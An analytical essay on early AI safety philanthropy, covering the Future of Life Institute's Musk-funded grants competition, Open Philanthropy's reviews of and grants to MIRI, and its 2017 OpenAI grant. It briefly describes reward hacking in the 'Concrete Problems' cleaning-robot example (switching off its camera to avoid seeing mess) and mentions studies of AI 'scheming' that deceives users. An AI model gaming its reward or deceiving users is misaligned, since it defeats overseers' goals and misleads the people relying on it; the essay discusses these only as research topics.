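Musk announced his donation four days after the letter. In a video he spoke of outcomes from which human civilisation might not recover. The *Popular Science* writer, who had just told readers that the letter was not really about superintelligence, added an update admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence, or had underestimated "just how panicked Elon Musk is". The Christian Science Monitor ran the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015).

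The same thing happened in July, when the institute announced the winners the week the film *Terminator Genisys* opened. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, warned that the Terminator story distracted people from the real issues. The website of the Oxford Martin School, where some of the researchers worked, nevertheless carried a news report titled *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

A funder can choose its words carefully and still have little influence over press coverage if the donor is more famous than the research. Musk's gift paid for studies of software verification and legal liability, but it also gave reporters a new reason to write about robot uprisings. It is unclear how much coverage the gift added, because newspapers had been quoting Musk and Hawking for months and would surely have continued.

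Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, put some of the blame on the institute. Littman (2015) thought many of his colleagues had signed the letter simply because they wanted to avoid the technology's pitfalls. But reporters seized on the phrase "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and treated it as an admission that researchers might be building something uncontrollable. He also thought the letter implied that AI researchers were oblivious to the dangers, which he called "simply untrue". His essay is the clearest evidence that a letter intended to win over AI researchers could offend one of them. The offence was limited, however, because he ended by welcoming an open discussion about making AI "robust and beneficial", the institute's own phrase.

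### Buy-in before the money

Musk gave the letter as his reason for donating. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the institute's announcement, which Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reprinted. This probably exaggerates the letter's influence on him. He had called AI an existential threat three months earlier, had just spoken at the conference, and sat on the institute's advisory board, which the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) noted. The letter more likely changed how other people saw his money. A professor deciding whether to apply could see that the president of the AAAI and half a dozen people at Google had already endorsed the subject.

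The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) set out the competition's rules. (An RFP, or request for proposals, is a public call in which a funder names a subject and researchers compete for grants.) The institute planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's gift in this first round. Ordinary projects could expect $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years, and a research centre on AI policy could expect up to $1.5 million. About half the money was to go to computer science, and the rest to policy, law, ethics, economics and education.

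Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget and a CV by 1 March. A review panel screened these and invited the best applicants to write full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists then ranked them. The first-round reviewers were mostly professors of AI, law and economics, with some people from industry, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An International Request for Proposals*.

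The institute wanted to fund work that would otherwise go undone, so it told applicants that a proposal suited to the National Science Foundation or a company's research budget would generally be a poor fit. This meant that conventional experts were judging research outside the mainstream. Their approval gave a speculative project the kind of endorsement that MIRI had lacked in the years when Karnofsky set its arguments aside. The danger was that they would favour the proposals most like their own work.

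On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners from almost 300 applications, or about one in eight. They were to share about $7 million (Tegmark, 2015, *And the winners are…*). The winners included Dietterich; Manuela Veloso, a past president of the AAAI; and Francesca Rossi, president of the other large AI society (Future of Life Institute, *$11M AI safety research program launched*). Veloso planned to make AI systems explain their decisions, and Dietterich wanted them to notice when they met a situation their designers had not foreseen. But the experts on the panel also supported people unlike themselves. They backed a MIRI researcher and recommended $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the total, for a policy centre under Bostrom.

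The competition won support from senior researchers, who advised on the conference, reviewed proposals and applied for grants. An application is better evidence of support than a signature, because it takes work and puts the applicant's name to a plan. But it is imperfect evidence, since researchers also apply because they need money.

### Open Philanthropy's influence on the choice

Open Philanthropy, then still part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had followed the competition since its announcement. Howie Lempel, the programme officer in charge, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised the foundation and now heads the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Around May, the foundation told the institute that it planned to give at least $1 million, and after attending the panel's final meeting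 in late June, it settled on $1,186,000. It explained its reasoning in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

The extra money solved an accounting problem. Musk's gift came in three equal parts of $2 million a year, so if the panel funded projects shorter than three years, some of the money for the later years would go unused. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction, and Lempel also helped about ten applicants spread their budgets over three years.

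The foundation hoped that the prospect of its money would give it a role in the selection, and it did. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 first-round proposals. Ten of these advanced to the second round, where four received grants, four were rejected, and two were either rejected or had already been withdrawn. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), the foundation had the impression, but was not certain, that the ten would not have advanced without him.

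Open Philanthropy took the four successes as a sign that Amodei's presence had helped, since these proposals had survived a second review. That would be good evidence if the second review was independent of him, but the foundation did not explain how much he took part in the final decisions. It also lacked an obvious comparison, the second-round success rate of proposals he had not championed. If half of those won grants, four out of ten would look unimpressive.

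The competition shows more clearly how much influence a small donor can have. Open Philanthropy supplied about 17% of the money, after the institute had gathered the signatures and the applicants, and one of its advisers may have decided the outcome for four of the 37 projects. If he had poor judgement or favoured one camp, the harm would have spread beyond the foundation's share of the money.

### What went wrong

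Researchers had about six weeks after Musk's announcement to send in a first proposal, and the panel met less than six weeks after the full proposals arrived. GiveWell thought that more planning, a looser schedule and more advice from people who had run grants competitions in AI would have helped. Some applicants could not tell which kinds of research were eligible. The institute capped overheads (the share of a grant that a university keeps for its running costs) at 15%, and other applicants did not know whether to negotiate with their universities about them.

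The pressure on applicants to ask for less money probably did more harm. The call for proposals had suggested grants of $100,000 and up, but the institute then told finalists, on the advice of its AI reviewers, that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to win. A professor at a leading laboratory had to write up to 15 pages for a small chance at a modest sum. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed, but other applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds.

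GiveWell suspected that this was one reason the winners included relatively little deep learning, the technique behind the recent advances in recognising speech and images. It never asked the people who withdrew, so this is a guess. If the guess is right, the competition lost support among the researchers whose methods were advancing fastest, and the signatures of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun would have hidden that loss. Research on older methods could still be useful, but it was less likely to involve the students and laboratories that would build the next systems.

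The low budgets still puzzled the foundation two years later. Many of the three-year projects averaged around $60,000 a year, less than the foundation expected one graduate student to cost. The institute had wanted the most research per dollar, and funding 37 teams did spread the subject widely. But a professor who cannot afford a student to work on a new topic will probably fit the topic around existing work.

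The institute also had a reason to make the proposals sound good, because it was helping Open Philanthropy judge them while asking the foundation for money. Based on a poll of reviewers, it estimated for the foundation how many first-round proposals were of high quality. When the foundation's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. Donors who rely on a grantee to describe the demand for their money should expect overestimates like this, even from people they like.

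The institute had no press professional for the grants, despite the coverage they attracted. Open Philanthropy called this a risk but was pleased with the publicity overall, which seems generous given the headlines. It blamed itself for not telling the institute how much time it needed to check the press release about its grant, and the two had a "relatively significant misunderstanding" when the announcement came.

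### Old research under a new label

The Future of Life Institute knew that researchers might describe what they were already doing as safety research. It called this "fishing for money", and its guide for applicants included a question from an imaginary researcher who hoped to "repackage" a mainstream project. The institute answered that it would not fund such proposals and would not renew any it had funded by mistake. Applicants had to explain how the proposed work fitted their present research, and recipients of multi-year grants had to report annually.

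By 2017, Open Philanthropy had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that nominally addressed safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. It gave no examples and no estimate of how common such proposals were.

Relabelling is hard to prevent because relabelled work tends to meet the review criteria. The institute asked reviewers to consider whether the team was qualified and whether the work was feasible in the time available. A team that has spent years on a problem does well on both criteria, and is also the most likely to continue the work without a grant. The institute also accepted near-term problems if solving them was likely to be an important first step towards controlling advanced AI, which made relabelling even harder to prevent. A method for making a self-driving car cautious in unfamiliar conditions might honestly qualify, but a car company might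 also have paid for it.

When a researcher does relabel old work, the grant has almost no counterfactual effect on safety, although it may free other money for something else. It can also do harm by making the field look larger than it is, because a funder that counts papers and professors may conclude that enough people are working on the open problems. A strict test of novelty, however, would turn away experienced researchers whose existing methods the field needs.

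### What the grant can take credit for

The foundation's 2017 review is the main evidence of results. About eight of the 37 projects had been "below the bar" for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. After reading their first-year reports, it judged that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. It also believed that the four projects Amodei had championed were funded largely because of its involvement. The foundation was therefore responsible for eight to 12 projects, depending on how many of the four were among the eight. Even eight may be too many, because the institute might have funded some of them anyway by trimming the other grants.

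Open Philanthropy was less enthusiastic about the competition as a whole than those figures suggest. Of the 37 projects, Daniel Dewey, who wrote up his impressions with Lempel, considered four particularly likely to help the field grow. The two thought another nine promising enough that the foundation might have funded them directly. They would probably not have chosen the six projects on policy and strategy, and they thought that eight grants had gone to people in effective altruism who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work without the competition. They had low confidence in all these opinions because they had not studied the projects in depth.

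The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops by then. That is a little more than one paper per project after a year and a half, which is respectable for small grants, but the count would also include other work relabelled as AI safety research. The number of workshops is a weaker measure because it includes those that grantees merely took part in. Open Philanthropy thought its effect on these totals was probably small, since the competition would have gone ahead without it.

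It also listed some wider benefits. One grantee, Jacob Steinhardt, ran a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016. The National Science Foundation consulted Russell about a call for proposals, and he argued for including language like the institute's. However, the official contacted him partly because of the open letter, which came out months before Open Philanthropy decided to give anything. Open Philanthropy also had the impression that press articles had recently become more accurate and more sympathetic, but could not tell whether the competition was responsible.

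The reviewers had ties to what they were reviewing. Dewey had helped to run the competition, and the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) names him as a principal author of the research priorities on which the competition was based. Lempel was judging his own grant, and Steinhardt was one of the foundation's technical advisers. The institute's staff read the review before publication. The foundation had disclosed in 2015 that its staff had friends, former colleagues and a housemate among the applicants or their organisations.

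The review was still fairly candid. Lempel thought the grant had been worth the money but was less sure that it had been worth his time. The unflattering findings, such as the low budgets and the worry about relabelling, are the most reliable, because the reviewers had no reason to invent them. The verdict that six of the eight extra projects went fairly well is less reliable, because it rests on progress reports by grantees who needed the institute to renew their funding. The foundation also mostly avoided naming projects so as not to damage their reputations. That was considerate towards a fragile field, but it meant that an outside expert could not tell which eight projects to check.

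## Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Future of Life Institute had won the support of well-known AI researchers before it had money to spend, but MIRI had much less of their support. In September 2016, four months after Karnofsky warned against premature research agendas, Open Philanthropy announced a $500,000 grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about its research. The foundation explained its reasons at length and published many of the experts' reviews, so outsiders can see how a funder judged an agenda that lacked researchers' support.

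### What MIRI was working on

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years it mostly wrote about AI risk and tried to interest other people in it. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced an agenda with six supporting papers, and MIRI later named the agenda "Agent Foundations".

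MIRI wanted to work out what good reasoning and good decisions would be for a very capable machine, before anyone knew how to build one. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists four problems in this area. The machine needs a model of a world that contains the machine itself, a rule for making decisions, and a way to reason about machines more capable than itself, such as its successors. It also has to handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what it already knows but it has not had time to work out.

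*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates logical uncertainty with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit should presumably give this claim a probability of 10%. Standard probability theory allows uncertainty about a coin toss that nobody has seen, but not about a calculation that nobody has done. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. In formal logic every statement implies every true statement, so if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

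A better theory would have to meet at least two requirements. First, the ten claims "the digit is a 0", "the digit is a 1" and so on exclude one another, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, even before anyone does the calculation. Second, if there is no quick way to find the digit, each claim should get a probability of about 10%, because that is how often similar claims turn out to be true. Someone who is certain the digit is a 7 and rules out the other nine meets the first requirement but not the second. Meeting both is easy for this one digit, but it is hard to find a single method that does so for every mathematical statement.

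MIRI's researchers found such a method by treating probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose the market priced "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for many far-off digits of pi in a row. A trader could sell a share each time for 30 cents and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, making an average profit of 20 cents per share. Over enough digits, the profit would grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues required that no trader with limited computing power and a limited tolerance for losses could make such unlimited profits, which pushes the price towards 10 cents. They proved that an algorithm can satisfy this requirement and that many other signs of good reasoning follow from it. They also called the result "ultimately impractical", because the algorithm wastes computing power and may take an extremely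 long time to reach sensible prices.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, explained the connection to AI risk. He thought that any advanced AI would have to reason about computations too long to carry out, and he doubted that people could make it safe unless they understood in principle how it did so. He did not expect anyone to build advanced AI out of formal logic, but he considered logic the best tool mathematicians had for stating the problem. *MIRI update and fundraising case* adds that progress may speed up as AI approaches human ability, leaving researchers little time to change direction.

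### The review

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially good. The foundation had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because a large grant would mostly pay for new hires. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty. The fifth, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was a program that let a proof-checking system reason about its own proofs. One possible use was software that installs a new version of itself only after checking that the new version is sound.

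Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah of Google and Paul Christiano of Berkeley took part as technical advisers. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. The foundation also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student to judge how new and how difficult the work was. Daniel Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety. Dewey, Karnofsky, the advisers and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, then met for a day to compare impressions.

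No outsider reviewed logical induction, the market method, which was the result MIRI thought most impressive. MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of it and wrote their own reviews.

The selection put MIRI at a disadvantage in two other ways. Soares regarded two of the papers as halves of one result, because each dealt with one of the two requirements in the pi example. He found neither very compelling alone and was interested in the fact that the simple methods for meeting each requirement did not work together, but the outside reviewers assessed the papers separately. The reviewers also did not receive another result he had proposed, which he thought had at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, a higher chance than he gave any of the papers they did receive.

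### The verdict

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. It also reached the "particularly tentative" conclusion that MIRI's research agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. Some advisers thought a version of the research could be quite valuable if someone pursued it well, but they agreed strongly that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced large language models, so that condition looks much closer to being met than it did in 2016.

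Reviewers mostly found the papers competent but unimpressive. From its advisers' discussion, the foundation got the impression that an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce the five results in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially better. This comparison was unflattering because MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone. It was also rough, because it covered only a selection of MIRI's work, weighted towards recent hires, and did not account for the effort of finding the problems.

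Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows how much even qualified readers could differ. One of the papers concerned predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays. An outside reviewer thought that any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two". Another, who had found gaps in the published proof, estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and perhaps a month or two more to write a correct proof.

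Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the exception. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and recommended supporting further work. One of the foundation's advisers also thought it was the most impressive MIRI paper they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research, because future AI systems would probably not reason by proving theorems. A second adviser thought it was about as promising as other safety research, including proposals to the Future of Life Institute. A funder that judged the papers only on technical difficulty would have liked this one best, even though the advisers disagreed about whether it would make AI safer.

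One of the papers on logical uncertainty described a reasoner that would respect certain logical patterns, given enough time to think. An adviser objected that a system can miss such patterns and still be safe, as long as it knows how unsure it is, and that a system with the guarantee might be dangerously overconfident if it had to act after a limited time. Soares answered that he wasn't aiming for perfection and wanted simple models that filled basic gaps in the theory of reasoning. His answer explains why MIRI had set the problem up this way, but not how an engineer would use the theory to build a machine that has to act by a deadline.

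### The charge of putting researchers off

Open Philanthropy also believed that the way MIRI talked about AI safety had harmed the field. It described MIRI's communication as often idiosyncratic and undiplomatic, and reported instances of unprofessional behaviour by MIRI's staff. It thought that, as a result, mainstream AI researchers had often become more dismissive of the problem of giving machines the right goals, or had been reluctant to work on safety for fear of being associated with MIRI. It expected that MIRI might do more damage of this kind.

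This is the loss of trust that Karnofsky had warned about, and it resembles the cryobiologists' fear of any link with cryonics. The foundation had spoken to many AI researchers, so it was in a good position to notice. But it did not name a researcher who had stayed away or describe an incident, and it could not say how many of the dismissive researchers would have been dismissive anyway. (Andrew Ng, for one, had given reasons that had nothing to do with MIRI's manners.)

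Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI money, partly because it expected to ask MIRI's staff for more of their time, both for advice and to raise its concerns about their conduct. A funder that refuses all contact with an organisation it considers tactless has little influence over its behaviour, but a grant also helps the organisation continue its communications.

### What $500,000 was supposed to mean

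Open Philanthropy could have given MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers. It thought one could make a case for any sum from nothing to that amount. It chose $500,000, the figure that it felt "will most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI", to show that it saw substantial value in the organisation but did not endorse it enough to meet all its needs.

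Open Philanthropy made the grant for several reasons. It was uncertain about its own verdict, and it wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field. The advisers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having described the problem of machines with the wrong goals at length as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention. Part of the grant also compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

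The foundation expected to give similar amounts to academics in the upper part of its range, so someone who saw only the size of the grant could reasonably have inferred that it thought MIRI's research was as good as theirs. The foundation had to explain in writing that it did not. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date and told supporters that it was not a full endorsement and that the reviews were "generally negative". Anyone who read either organisation's account would have understood this, but nobody checked whether the AI researchers whose opinion mattered had read either one or had noticed the grant at all.

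### MIRI's reply

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. For the paper on delays, Soares gave a 35% chance that outside reviewers would call it bad, 57% that they would say "meh" and 8% that they would call it good. For the other paper on logical uncertainty that he paired with it, the chances were 20%, 60% and 20%. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI predicted more broadly that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much longer discussions.

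If that was right, the reviews said little about MIRI's progress. Suppose the foundation had started out thinking there was a 50% chance that MIRI had made real progress. Suppose also that reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if it had, and 95% of the time if it hadn't. A poor set of reviews should then lower the chance of progress only slightly:

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 46%

If reviewers overlooked real progress only 20% of the time, the same reviews would lower the chance to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the main question was whether qualified outsiders could recognise progress on such an agenda.

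The favourable review of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper suggests that reviewers could sometimes recognise a good idea. Soares had given the paper only a 10% chance of a good outside review. But it was the paper that fitted best into an existing specialty, with established tools and earlier work to compare it with, so its success doesn't show that reviewers would have recognised a good idea that belonged to no specialty. And a group that had made no progress could have predicted bad reviews just as confidently, so MIRI's predictions of bad reviews are not evidence that its work was good.

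Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a more radical objection before the reviews, in an email that Soares appended to his reply. He thought that useful safety ideas would turn out to be simple enough for a reviewer to think "Oh I could have thought of that", and that an impressive proof was a sign that MIRI was still confused. On this view, it was wrong to ask how long a graduate student would need to repeat the work. The objection has some merit, because stating a problem clearly can be harder than solving it. But it gives a funder no obvious way to tell good ideas from bad ones, since bad ideas can also be simple.

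Soares traced the disagreement to two beliefs. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research could more easily change which kind of advanced AI people built first. If he was wrong about the second, researchers would finish a theory of reasoning only after people had built a different kind of advanced AI.

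Soares had a better argument about counterfactual effect. One adviser preferred research on existing learning algorithms, such as the work that fixed a popular method's systematic overoptimism. Soares agreed that such research was valuable, but expected other machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI. A donor should take that argument seriously, although a problem may also be neglected because experts have examined it and correctly decided not to pursue it.

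### An agenda from the mainstream

The four advisers had just helped to write their own agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). It described five problems that researchers could begin testing on existing systems. Six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote it, so it had the support of respected machine-learning researchers from the start.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate the problems. The robot might knock over a vase to reach a mess faster. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera. It should treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but it can't ask people about every object. While it experiments with ways of mopping, it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

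For each problem, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed possible solutions and why they might fail. For example, a designer could penalise the robot for any difference between the office now and the office at the start. The robot would then leave the vase alone, but it would also try to stop other people from moving anything. The designer could instead compare the office with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. That is better, but if the robot is carrying a heavy box, "doing nothing" means dropping it. A machine-learning student could turn either idea into an experiment within weeks.

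Amodei and colleagues also differed from MIRI in tone. They expected AI to be overwhelmingly beneficial, and thought that discussing extreme scenarios such as superintelligence was unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation. This was the kind of nuanced messaging Karnofsky wanted, and it let researchers work on safety without endorsing MIRI's predictions.

MIRI saw "a fair bit of overlap" between this paper and its own plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), a July announcement, introduced a second agenda centred on machine learning, which was to take about half of MIRI's time. Open Philanthropy did not review this agenda thoroughly because MIRI had barely started on it.

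The shared authorship weakens the review as a test of MIRI's agenda. All four advisers who judged MIRI's research had recently co-written a paper that took a different view of what safety research should be. They probably shared a preference for problems that can be tested on real systems, and Open Philanthropy was already interested in funding work related to their paper. They may still have judged fairly, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI.

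*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the five problems part of a "commonly cited taxonomy", compares three of them with real cases, and looks for what such frameworks do not adequately address. Wide acceptance made the agenda useful for building the field, but did not guarantee that it covered the right dangers.

### Why the grants grew

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. A year earlier, it had expected to wait two years before reassessing MIRI in depth.

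Open Philanthropy changed its mind largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was so excited about MIRI's research. The foundation was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now had a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

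The enthusiastic review was new evidence because the reviewer had read a result that the outside reviewers of 2016 never saw, even though a funder that keeps asking experts will eventually find an enthusiast for almost anything. For a speculative project, excitement from one excellent scientist also matters more than mild approval from ten. But the review could not settle whether logical induction would make any AI system safer. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) later called the method the "crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature", but this praise comes from within the specialty and does not settle that question either.

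The foundation's other reason for making a large grant to MIRI was that it had by then made several more grants in the field, so this one would no longer look like an outsized endorsement. This reasoning makes sense if the audience compares grants with one another. It also means that the foundation gave MIRI less in 2016 partly because it had made few other grants in the field.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years, bringing the total for its three grants to about $6.9 million. It saw the pros and cons much as before, and based the amount on the combined judgements of its committee for effective altruism support. While the 2017 and 2019 grants overlapped, they together provided roughly $2.6 million a year, far more than the $1.5 million it had earlier decided against. The published explanation for the 2019 grant was two short paragraphs, and the fullest explanation was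 for the 2016 grant, the smallest of the three.

MIRI, which Open Philanthropy had considered a clumsy communicator, later turned from research to public communication. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, MIRI described the book and its publicity as something it had never tried before, and suggested that donors could judge from it how well MIRI handled unfamiliar work. The grants are only loosely linked to this change, since the last of them was meant to cover only two years. But the 2017 and 2019 grants were for general support, which helps to sustain an organisation even if it later does something the funder would not have chosen.

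### Two ways to be wrong

Open Philanthropy could have erred by funding a weak research agenda or by rejecting a good one because it looked strange by established standards.

There is some evidence that the grants drew money and talent away from better research. The leading AI systems came from deep learning, where the advisers had expected Agent Foundations to be least useful, and MIRI itself moved on to other work. If the agenda was weak, the foundation's $6.9 million might have paid for better research elsewhere, and some talented mathematicians spent years on the wrong problems. There is much less evidence that the grants damaged the reputation of other safety research. *Concrete Problems* gave mainstream researchers another way into the field, and the foundation had made its doubts public.

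The best evidence for the second mistake comes from before the grant. A funder that had insisted on buy-in during the 2000s would have given MIRI nothing, because almost no established AI researchers were interested in its subject. By 2016, the foundation and its advisers valued MIRI's early writing enough to pay for it retroactively. The established researchers had been wrong to ignore the problem, even if the advisers were right to doubt MIRI's approach. A scientist who is good at judging proofs may still be poor at judging which questions matter, so a funder has reason to ask for the two opinions separately.

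A modest grant was a reasonable compromise in 2016, because it let MIRI's research continue until the foundation could see logical induction, the result MIRI was proudest of. The grant was less useful for finding out who was right. Logical induction won an admirer, but nobody had specified what would count as evidence that it was useful for safety, and three grants later the foundation's account of the pros and cons had barely changed.

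### Has safety research drifted too far from universities?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy saw MIRI's limited contact with academia as a weakness. Much of the field now works outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article that appeared after the foundation's change of name, argued that this separation has gone too far. (Transformer is an online publication about AI, and it disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.)

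The article partly supports the earlier worry about reputation. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics regarded research on making AI follow human values as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". But she called safety a "super, super hot topic" among students today. If MIRI did scare researchers away, that did not stop a later generation from taking an interest.

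Safety researchers left universities for practical reasons. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no computer science department could afford. Academic publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, said the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Many researchers therefore post their findings on LessWrong, an online forum popular in the field, or on a more selective sister site where authors must earn the trust of existing members before posting.

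Transformer described the harm that might result from many AI safety non-profits and training programmes depending on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving alone had spent more than $205 million on preparing for transformative AI since January 2024, some of it at universities. Funders and researchers in the San Francisco area often share offices, friends and sometimes partners. Researchers in such a group can mistake agreement for evidence, and a few favoured ideas can receive most of the money.

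Critics think this has already happened with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts inside an AI model do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some language researchers complained that newcomers were rediscovering existing methods because they did not engage with academic conferences. A group of scientists made a related criticism of studies of "scheming", in which AI systems appear to deceive their users. They compared these studies with research 50 years ago by scientists who badly wanted to find language in apes and read too much into what the apes did.

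These are opinions and anecdotes, and the article doesn't compare the error rates of safety papers written inside and outside universities. Academic review has problems too. Overworked computer science reviewers increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviews, and the two reviewers of MIRI's paper on delays differed by more than a factor of ten on how hard it was.

Still, one of those reviewers found gaps in the paper's central proof. Soares had written beforehand that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect. The reviewer did not call it incorrect, and suspected that someone could repair the proof with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

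## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

OpenAI employed several of the leading AI researchers, whereas MIRI worked at some distance from them. Karnofsky had wanted Open Philanthropy to stay close to such people, and in March 2017 it pursued that aim on a much larger scale than before. It recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory just over a year old, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

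A grant to a laboratory that leading researchers admire can help it build the technology the funder is worried about, and build it sooner. This danger was almost the opposite of the one with the grant to MIRI.

### The terms and the personal ties

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work, and Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and the foundation responded with this proposal. The foundation wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership, although it expected general support for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself.

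Open Philanthropy wanted to be closely involved with a laboratory that was trying to build transformative AI and had the talent to do it. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Such a laboratory could give safety researchers a good place to work and make their subject more respectable elsewhere. The foundation also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead in AI, so it preferred being able to react to events over betting on one line of research. It expected that, if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks.

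Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance. The laboratory released ChatGPT in 2022, and by May 2026 it was worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But this doesn't show that the grant did good, because OpenAI's growing importance increased both the value of any influence over it and the harm from speeding it up.

The foundation had relied heavily on its technical advisers in picking out OpenAI and DeepMind. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation disclosed all of this on the grant page. Five months later, it generally stopped publishing such relationships, as Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* describes.

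In a field this small, the people best able to judge an AI laboratory often worked at one, so some overlap was hard to avoid. Open Philanthropy also talked to other laboratories and safety groups before deciding. But it had published pages of expert criticism before giving MIRI $500,000, and it included no comparable review in its explanation of the OpenAI grant, which was 60 times as large.

### From a safety grant to faster AI

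The feared harm starts with hiring. A grant pays for salaries and computers, and idealistic researchers take a respected safety funder's support as a sign that joining the laboratory is a good way to reduce the risk. With more talent, the laboratory progresses faster. Safety researchers may contribute to this, since a system that does what people want is easier to sell. Competitors then spend more to catch up, and everyone has less time to solve the safety problems. By now the funder has friends at the laboratory and a reputation tied to it, so it has reasons not to criticise the laboratory, and outsiders have reason to doubt its praise.

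Any of these steps can fail. A researcher who joins OpenAI because of the grant might otherwise have joined a competitor, and competitors may already be working as fast as they can. In its published case for the grant, the foundation did not weigh the danger of acceleration.

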